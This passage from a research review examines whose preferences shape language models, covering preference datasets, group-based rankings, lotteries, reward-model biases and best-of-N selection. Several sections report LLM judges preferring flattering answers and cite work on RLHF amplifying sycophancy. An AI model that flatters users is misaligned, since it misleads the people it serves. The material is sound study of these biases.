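3. Up to four models, chosen at random from 21, answered the opening message in about 50 words each. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100.
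4. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which now offered two sampled answers at every turn.

The two samples in step 4 were more similar to each other than answers from different models were, and their ratings were closer together. At least for short answers, the choice of model may therefore matter more to users than the choice between one model's samples.

In the survey, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average importance ratings of 87 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values or culture, rating this 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

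Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others. The ranking changed with the raters' location. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

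Chance probably accounts for part of these movements. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were roughly tied. A hundred people gave only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models, so the win rate between two equally good models would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A seven-place move within one region is therefore weak evidence that preferences differ by region.

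PRISM's ranking also differed from that of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to both and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on LMArena, while open models such as Zephyr did better. LMArena's visitors ask more about programming and other practical tasks, so the difference may be due to the questions as much as the people.

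### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a narrow panel picks a model for a whole population. Using the US sample, they proceeded in this way:

1. They drew a panel at random. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over.
2. The model with the panel's highest average rating became everyone's model.
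3. They measured how well that model suited the full sample, and separately how well it suited participants who were not men, were not white, or were under 45. One measure was the average rating. The other was how often people gave the model their top rating when it was among those on offer.
4. They repeated the draw many times and compared the results for each kind of panel.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. All-male panels served the population less well than mixed panels of the same size. White panels appeared to serve the population better on average than representative panels did, but they left non-white participants worse off.

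A uniform panel can have this effect if it picks the majority's favourite more reliably than a random panel does. Suppose that white people make up 75% of a population and prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers B 60% of the time. The population as a whole then prefers A 55% of the time. If each panel member has one vote, a random panel sometimes picks B by chance, but an all-white panel rarely does. The last two columns show how often people would get the model they prefer.

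| Panel | Chance of picking A | Whole population | Non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 random people | 84% | 53.4% | 43.1% |
| 101 white people | 98% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| 1,001 random people | 99.9% | 55.0% | 40.0% |

In this example, a large representative panel serves non-white people no better than a white one. The small random panel serves them slightly better only because it makes more mistakes. Representative recruitment gives minorities a vote, but when only one model can be chosen, their votes may not change the choice. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result.

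They also caution that the samples were small and that matching the census on three traits does not make a sample representative in other ways. They add that groups may have chosen different models because they had talked about different things, which the simulation cannot separate from a difference in taste. The British sample gave similar results, as did a version that filled in missing ratings with estimates, a useful check because the average participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models.

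No panel could have found a model that suited most people. The most popular model among US participants won 45% of the time when it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of its randomly chosen rivals in more than half of those conversations.

### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, had enough raters to measure group differences more precisely. Their project, HUMAINE, collected votes on 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recruited for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

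Participants chose their own topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two anonymous models at once. They then chose the better model overall, or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities such as communication style.

Petrova and colleagues added a term for the rater to the Bradley-Terry model. For a given rater, the advantage of model i over model j is

η = θᵢ − θⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

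Here θ is a model's general appeal, and u is the sum of three adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to exp(η), ν and exp(−η), so a larger ν means more ties. Fitting all three traits together helps attribute a preference to the right trait. For example, if one party's supporters were mostly old, a taste common among old people would be less likely to appear as a political difference. The researchers then weighted the results to match the census.

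Age divided raters most. The table shows how far a model's rank within a group differed, on average, from its overall rank.

| Trait | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

If a group's ranking of 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average shift would be about 9.3 places. Age groups therefore largely agreed, and political and ethnic groups agreed even more.

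An individual model's rank could still differ widely between groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. A company that relied on young Americans' votes would therefore have chosen a model that older Britons ranked much lower.

Participants agreed most about which model was best overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and ranked first on all four narrower qualities. Older participants ranked it first in both countries. Each age group declared ties on communication style in 17% to 20% of comparisons. On task performance, ties rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest. Participants declared ties on trust and safety in 65% of all comparisons, probably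 because few ordinary conversations test either.

These rank shifts do not measure how much worse off anyone is with a badly chosen model. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste could move one of them several places. The statistical method also pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, which may understate the effect of traits that divide people into many small groups, as politics does here. Petrova and colleagues did not stratify by gender or education, so their finding that age matters most applies only to a comparison of three traits in two English-speaking countries.

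### A French-language pool of voters

Raters on a public website are harder to describe because they choose to take part. The French government opened such a site, compar:IA, in October 2024 to collect preference data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. French made up 1.5% of a dataset of a million conversations from the original Chatbot Arena team.

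Visitors write whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. They are unpaid and need no account, which makes it easy for people without technical knowledge to take part. But it also means the site records almost nothing about voters, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population, the way Petrova and colleagues reweighted theirs, or check whether older and younger voters agree.

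The site has ranked models since November 2025, using a Bradley-Terry model and updating the ranking weekly. Termignon and colleagues warn that the ranking reflects who chose to vote and what they asked. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for 32% of topics. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026, about five times the number of visitors the site had received by February. If many of them vote, a model's rank could change because the voters are different, even if nobody has changed their opinion of it.

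Votes in French are still better evidence of what French speakers want than votes in English are. French speakers also chose the questions themselves, which avoids a weakness of studies that translate English prompts.

### A lottery instead of a winner

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose replacing the single winner with probabilities of using each model. They start from an older voting method, the maximal lottery. For each pair of models, the margin Mᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, minus the number of times j beat i, divided by the number of comparisons. A maximal lottery gives each model i a probability pᵢ such that

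Σᵢ pᵢ Mᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every model j

No rival wins more than half the time against a model drawn from the lottery. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. No ranking fits these results, but a lottery that gives each model a one-third chance meets the condition. Adding a near-copy of a model does not distort the result, because the model and its near-copy split the probability the model had alone.

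A maximal lottery still works when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it does not protect minorities. If one model beats every other, even by 51% to 49%, it gets a probability of 1. When Khalaf and colleagues pooled LMArena votes from people who wrote in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, the lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time.

Their alternative, the robust lottery, keeps the groups' votes separate. It uses the probabilities that give the best worst-case result against any rival model and any allowed change in the mix of groups. The setting ρ limits how much of the total weight can move between groups. At ρ = 0, the method is an ordinary maximal lottery, while at ρ = 1 it covers every possible mix, including a population made up entirely of the worst-served group.

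In the egg example, the result depends heavily on ρ. With an 80/20 split, moving up to 30% of the weight never puts the minority ahead, so the detailed answer gets no probability. If 40% can move, the detailed answer gets a probability of one sixth. At 80% or more it gets one half, the same as under the max-min rule and for the same reason. Someone therefore still has to decide how much protection a minority should have.

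On LMArena, the fully robust lottery split its probability among four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. It raised the win rate for the language group it served worst. Khalaf and colleagues also applied the method to HUMAINE votes on 15 models, grouping raters by ethnicity. They calculated the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As ρ increased, the worst-served groups' win rates rose and those of the best-served groups fell modestly.

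Some of their evidence for sharp disagreement between groups is weak. For five pairs of LMArena models, two randomly drawn language groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. But these were the pairs that divided voters most, out of 253. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, had only 5 votes in Chinese, 10 in Russian, 17 in Polish and 54 in English. With so few votes, language groups can easily favour different models by chance.

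A lottery is also drawn without regard to who is asking, so someone who dislikes Gemini may get it and someone who would be happiest with it may not. The lottery may be more practical as a way to identify a small set of models worth keeping available, which is also how Khalaf and colleagues present it.

### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when developers build models from different groups' ratings, which votes on finished models cannot show. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the questions related to gender, and a model without safety training wrote the answers, so raters saw plenty of objectionable text.

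The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven language models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

| Quality | How the groups rated the same answers | How the trained models differed |
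|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men's ratings 18% lower than women's | Women's ratings gave answers 3.5 points less toxic |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives' ratings about 27% higher than liberals' | Liberals' ratings gave answers 4.9 points more aware |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants' ratings 44% higher than white participants' | White participants' ratings gave answers 4.6 points more aware |

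The percentages in the middle column come from a regression on ordered categories and probably describe odds, so they should not be read as differences in average marks.

In each comparison, the model trained on the more lenient raters' ratings scored worse. A likely reason is that strict raters mark more answers as bad, which gives the model more examples to move away from. The lenient raters, such as Black participants, might still prefer the model trained on their own ratings, even though GPT-4o-mini scored it worse. Asking each group to judge the models trained on its ratings would be the most direct test of whether users lose out when others supply the training data, but Ali and colleagues did not report doing this.

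How much the choice of raters matters depends on the quality being rated. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the 3.5-point gap between women's and men's ratings. It improved emotional awareness by only 8.3 points, and the gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half that size.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings also mattered. Participants disagreed on 85% of the answers. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 22.9, and taking the majority's rating reduced it by 15.8. Training only on answers about which all raters agreed reduced it by just 3.9. Averaging leaves one rating per answer, so the amount of data alone does not explain why it worked better than a majority vote. An average still reflects the rating of a lone participant who found an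 answer very toxic, which a majority vote discards. But lower toxicity overall does not show that every group was better served.

### Demographics, individuals and topics

None of these studies measures how much of the variation in preferences is due to demographics, how much to individuals and how much to topics. Their partial evidence on each suggests that people within a group differ a great deal.

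The clearest figures come from Ali and colleagues, who used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much members of the same group agreed about the toxicity of the same answers. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Group | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Black participants | 0.44 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| White participants | 0.35 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |

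Subtracting alpha from 1 gives the observed disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected from random ratings. Two people in the same group therefore disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would have if their ratings had been assigned at random. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Two groups can still differ in their average ratings even when ratings vary widely within each group.

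Some apparent disagreement comes from individual people rating inconsistently. In a few cases, a PRISM participant rated an identical answer to an identical message more than once. The two ratings differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8 on the 100-point scale, so most people were consistent and a few were not. These cases are too few to estimate the noise in the whole dataset.

Groups can rate a model differently because they ask about different topics. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men asked more about aliens, and GPT-4 did badly on that subject, men would give GPT-4 lower ratings even if they judged every answer as women did. Groups in PRISM did ask somewhat different questions. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked more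 about abortion than people in any other region. Of the links the researchers tested between a trait and a topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

Yet a mix of people raised most topics. When Kirk and colleagues grouped nearly identical opening messages, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One group contained versions of "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Ratings still differed between people who had asked nearly the same thing, so topic cannot explain all the variation.

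A few percentages in these papers measure something other than the missing shares. In PRISM, features of the answers rather than the raters, such as length, formatting and refusals, explained about 6% of the variation in ratings. Petrova and colleagues report that combinations of traits, such as being both young and a Labour supporter, explained between 7% and 50% of certain differences between groups in how often people declared a tie, not in which model they preferred.

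Separating differences between groups from differences between individuals would require many people from each group to rate the same answers on several topics, and to rate some answers more than once to measure inconsistency. On present evidence, age seems to shift rankings more than ethnicity or politics do, but it is still a poor guide to which answer a person will like.

### Whose opinions reward models match

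In best-of-N, a reward model's scores replace people's votes, so the same concern about representation applies. *Reward Model Perspectives* compares the scores of seven open reward models with people's survey answers. The main test uses 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. It measures the reward models alone, not the outputs they would select.

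For each survey question, the method has four steps:

1. The reward model scores every answer option as a reply to the question.
2. The softmax function turns these scores into percentages, as if the reward model were a population giving its answers.
3. A measure called the Wasserstein distance compares these percentages with those of a demographic group. It counts how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many options along, to match the other.
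4. Dividing by the largest possible distance and subtracting from 1 gives an agreement score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a question has four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A reward model's scores give 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, while a group's answers are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The distance between the two distributions is 1.2 out of a possible 3, so the agreement score is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6.

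In a similar test with PRISM data, agreement with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. But a high score does not necessarily mean that a reward model reflects people's opinions. In the example above, a reward model that scored all four options equally would get 0.83 both with this group and with a group whose answers were exactly reversed. Some reward models may therefore match everyone fairly well only because their scores barely distinguish between the options. Those small differences in score would still decide the result in best-of-N, where only the order counts.

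The ranking of groups by how well they matched each reward model was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The worst-matched groups included members of certain religions and people with more extreme political views. The best-matched groups included people with incomes under $30,000, those who gave their political party as "other", and Southerners with less formal education.

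The reward models ranked income groups in nearly the same order (0.91) and largely agreed on political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). They agreed much less on levels of education (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.30), so the results do not identify one ethnic group that reward models generally match worst. Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the similarities may partly reflect shared training data.

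Agreement with a group's survey answers is only an indirect sign of how well a reward model serves its members. A religious person may disagree with the answer a reward model scores highest on abortion and still want the one it scores highest on a question about eggs. The poor match in opinions matters most when users ask about contested subjects and the candidate answers take different positions. Best-of-N could then repeatedly show users whose opinions match poorly answers that they find one-sided.

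A simple remedy would be to tell the reward model whose views to adopt. *Reward Model Perspectives* tests three ways of doing this by adding text before the survey question:

- a short first-person description, such as "I was born as a female";
- an instruction to answer as a member of the group would;
- a question about the trait, followed by the group's answer to it.

None of the three kinds of added text worked reliably. The effect sizes were small, at 0.086 for the description, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the question and answer. In most cases, the reward model matched the target group better without the added text.

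In a separate test, reward models chose between stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant sentences about a group. After the researchers added a description of a person, two models favoured stereotypes more often, one did so less often, and two barely changed. Adding a user's demographic details to the prompt could therefore make a reward model favour stereotypes more often without improving its predictions of what that user wants.

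Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and the seven reward models are old and mostly small. They were trained to score answers, not to follow instructions about whose standards to apply. A newer LLM judge might respond better to the same instruction, but members of each group named in the instruction would still differ from one another.

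## Raters' taste for familiar text and standard style

Raters may choose an answer because it resembles text they have seen before, even when the alternative is just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research that found people come to like what they see often, and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Such a bias could disadvantage users who prefer an unusual style, even if no rater dislikes that style.

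### How a small bias narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues write a reward model's score as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(x, y) = quality(y) + α × log P(y | x)

P is the probability that the base model, the language model before any chat training, gives to answer y. It stands in for how familiar the text feels, and α is the strength of the bias. With this score and a penalty weight λ, preference training leads to

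new probability of y = P(y | x)^γ × exp(quality(y) / λ) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/λ

If several answers are equally good, training raises their probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, as a temperature of 1/γ would. Suppose the short and detailed answers about the egg are equally good and α is 0.57, one of the estimates from Zhang and colleagues.

| Penalty weight λ | γ | Share of detailed answers |
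|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 0.7% |

Even a weak bias can have this effect with best-of-N. When quality is tied, any α above zero ranks the short answer higher, and best-of-4 then shows the detailed answer 2.6% of the time.

### Evidence from preference data

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters marked correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness mark, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This means that when one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, it gets the higher helpfulness mark about 59% of the time. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable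 one in 54% to 62% of pairs, but these comparisons did not hold correctness equal, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

Raters seem to prefer probable text, but some of that preference may be good judgement. Two answers can be equally correct while one is muddled or drifts off the question, and muddled text is usually improbable too. The probability a language model assigns to a text also may not match how familiar the text is to a particular rater.

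The estimates are also hard to use in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The two are the same for the egg answers, which count as single tokens. For 100-token answers, the same bias at a penalty weight of 0.1 would give a γ of about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The push towards typical text remains, but these figures don't show that it is strong enough to explain most of the narrowing.

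Their own measurements suggest that training on example answers is another large cause. They had successive versions of Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems, and scored how varied the results were. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model had seen any preference data, although preference training then roughly halved the remaining variety. Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

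### Whether training changes a model's taste as a judge

Training that makes a model write more predictably might also make it favor predictable writing when it serves as an LLM judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage from base model to DPO. Every version wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. A story counted as predictable if a base model gave high probability to each successive token.

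Training did make the writing more predictable. Stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and those from the trained versions of Zephyr were 24% to 25% less surprising, when scored by the other family's base model. Almost all of the change came with training on example answers, which had also caused most of the loss of variety in Tülu's poems.

When the question was which story was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Other habits changed more. When the question was which story was more creative, trained judges gave more weight to length, and one version of Zephyr preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

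This result counts against the idea that a model comes to rate predictable text higher because its own writing has become predictable. It does not contradict typicality bias in people, because no human rater took part in the main test. The judges were general language models given a prompt, not reward models. A reward model fitted to raters' choices could still copy a bias from its data. The study covers two small model families and one kind of writing.

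Each pair in the main test compared stories from different training stages, so the test could not separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for later-stage writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried to make pairs from one model that differed only in predictability. They got the less predictable stories by raising the temperature or by choosing the least predictable of the ordinary stories, but some of these stories contradicted themselves. In a blind reading, the two researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs are weak evidence, but they illustrate how readers can prefer probable text because it makes sense.

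### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. The researchers reason that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but that the most typical response to this request is a varied set of jokes. Asking for answers with a probability below 10% makes the results even more varied.

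On creative writing, this raised an automatic measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. With Tülu after DPO, it kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24%. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
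| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list produced almost all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all possible answers. Verbalized Sampling also takes more time and tokens, and smaller models sometimes write worse when asked for a list.

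Asking models for several options with probabilities has worked well on one narrow problem, the reuse of character names such as Elara and Elias in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. The method also separates naming from writing, so the stated probabilities may not account for the whole reduction.

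None of these tests measures whether the added variety includes what a particular group of users wants. Much also depends on whether the user or a reward model chooses from the list. A user who sees five answers about the egg can pick the detailed one, but a reward model that favors familiar text will still select the short one.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Familiarity is hard to measure, but researchers can add or remove features such as length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it, producing pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it by majority vote. Most of these people were Prolific participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, but the researchers judged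 the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| List format | 89.5% | about as often |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The reward models overvalued length, jargon and vagueness, but not lists or flattery. LLM judges did overvalue flattery, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

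Some of the preferences come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose an answer with a list over one without a list 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without jargon 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure was 20.9% in the controlled test. Outside that test, answers with technical terms may also be more expert or complete, so a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself instead of those qualities.

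### What best-of-N does with a taste in style

A simple calculation shows how these preferences could affect the answers users see. Suppose half of the candidates for every question have a feature, and the candidates are otherwise equally good. Suppose also that, on the share of questions given in the table above, the scorer ranks every candidate with the feature above every candidate without it, and that it does the reverse on the rest.

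| Feature | Share before selection | Best-of-5 with the reward models | Best-of-5 with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50% | 59% | 35% |
| Jargon | 50% | 48% | 23% |
| List format | 50% | 87% | about 87% |

The people who lose out differ from row to row. Selection makes answers longer, which hurts most people because the majority usually prefers the shorter version. It hardly changes the amount of jargon, so the harm is that it leaves in jargon most people dislike. The reward models score lists higher, which matches the majority's preference, so the people who lose out are those who wanted prose. A more accurate reward model would not help them, for the same reason that it would not help the minority in the egg example.

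There are many such people. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that, excluding ties, all three raters agreed on only about 42% of the list pairs and 16% of the length pairs. The paper does not break its results down by group, and the Prolific raters were all fluent English speakers with experience of rating AI output. The results therefore cannot show whether older people or second-language readers, for example, want shorter answers than others do.

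Real candidates also differ in quality, so the effects of selection should be smaller than in the table. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) measured these effects in answers by Llama 3 8B. As N grew, all four reward models tested selected more answers with lists and bold text. With a reward model that the researchers deliberately trained on biased data, the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4% and the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%.

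*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-N makes a trait more common when the trait is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers, and that a larger N gives these answers more weight. Best-of-N could therefore increase flattery even when the reward model scores flattery low on average, if the few highest-scoring answers are flattering.

Developers can correct a reward model's style preferences by retraining it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated a feature such as length, jargon or vagueness. After training on these three together, the reward models preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, the version with jargon about 23% and the vague version 38.5%. Their accuracy on a general benchmark fell by about 0.9%. The target is still the majority's taste, so retraining helps most people but not those whose taste differs.

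A correction for length can also look more effective than it is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examined a method that subtracts the expected effect of length from each score. Across all questions, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the correction strengthened the link between length and score in three of four reward models, which now favoured short answers. This would disadvantage users who want detail instead of those who want brevity. On mathematics problems, the link became stronger in all four models, but in favour of long answers.

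### Indian and American writers

A standard style can also shape what users write themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking a manager for two weeks' leave. While typing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and could accept one by pressing a key.

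| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

Indians saved 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the total time saved does not support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans gained more. Their conclusion depends on writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions, a ratio that was lower for Indians. This ratio does not subtract how fast people wrote without help, and Indians were slower to begin with. It also falls when someone accepts more suggestions without writing proportionally faster.

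They also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their texts (63.5% against 59.4%), which would mean extra work. But their significance test treated 100 resamples of the same data as independent observations, and the spread of those resamples suggests a four-point gap could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that each suggestion was less useful to Indians, but not that Indians saved less time overall.

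The evidence for a change of style is better. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American texts 90.6% of the time when they were written without suggestions, and 83.5% when they were written with them. For the leave requests, which mention no food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, and guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the requests written with suggestions. Suggestions also moved Indian texts towards Americans' unaided writing more than they moved American texts towards Indians' unaided writing (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12, both small). Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

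The content changed too. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. One participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one who used them wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, a difference that could be chance in groups of 24 and 36.

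Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the sampling settings or use a reward model, so their experiment cannot show whether raters' preferences caused the Western defaults. GPT-4o's training text alone may explain them. The experiment does show that a single default disadvantages people who find different text familiar. Best-of-N with a scorer that scores typical text higher would probably increase that disadvantage, because it would discard an unusual suggestion even when the model had produced one.

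### Whether a familiar style serves most readers

One argument for standard style is that most people find it easier to read. This is convincing for information such as a dosage or a train time, because a reader who has to work out an unfamiliar phrase loses time and may make a mistake. Many African American Language (AAL) speakers also preferred an agent that used Standard American English (SAE) for factual tasks.

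The reply is a weaker defence of the reward models themselves. People in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually preferred the shorter and plainer version, while the reward models scored padding and technical terms too highly. If people take fluent text to be truer, as psychological research suggests, some of their votes for familiar answers are also mistakes about accuracy and benefit no one. And text that is easy for the average reader may suit an Indian writing to an Indian manager less well. The benefit to most readers is a good reason to make a plain standard style the default, but not to filter out every alternative when a user would prefer one.

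### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may express no real preference for either style. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person rated two requests for the same method of sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

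Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to the absence of any preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages don't represent PRISM as a whole, because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency. Of the 683 pairs in which a participant gave ratings on very similar prompts, about 20% differed by at least 15 points. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument applies mainly to contested or unfamiliar questions, and to content that gives people little to prefer.

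Many raters often have no firm view on style, so a slight preference for familiar text can decide the vote. Suppose that 10% of raters want the detailed answer about the egg and the other 90% don't mind. If those who don't mind choose the more familiar short answer 59% of the time, as in a HelpSteer pair one standard deviation apart, the short answer wins 53% of all comparisons. Best-of-4 then shows it 97.4% of the time, although nobody has a settled preference for it.

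Removing inconsistent raters can shift the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Demographic traits predicted inconsistency poorly, so a developer would have to ask some questions twice to find these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. A developer could also let raters say that they have no preference, and give those answers no weight. In the egg example, only the 10% who wanted detail would then count, so the detailed answer would win.

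## Selecting outputs for a group or an individual

A pooled score ranks answers in the same order for everyone, even when their preferences differ. A developer can change this without retraining the language model that writes the answers by having each user compare a few answers, using a reward model that predicts different users' choices about equally well, or keeping several reward models whose rankings differ as people's do.

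### Asking the user to compare answers

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, propose a method called UserAlign. It represents each candidate answer y as a list of numbers φ(y), 64 for text and 512 for images, and represents the user's taste as a list of weights θ. The user prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(θ · φ(y) − θ · φ(y′))

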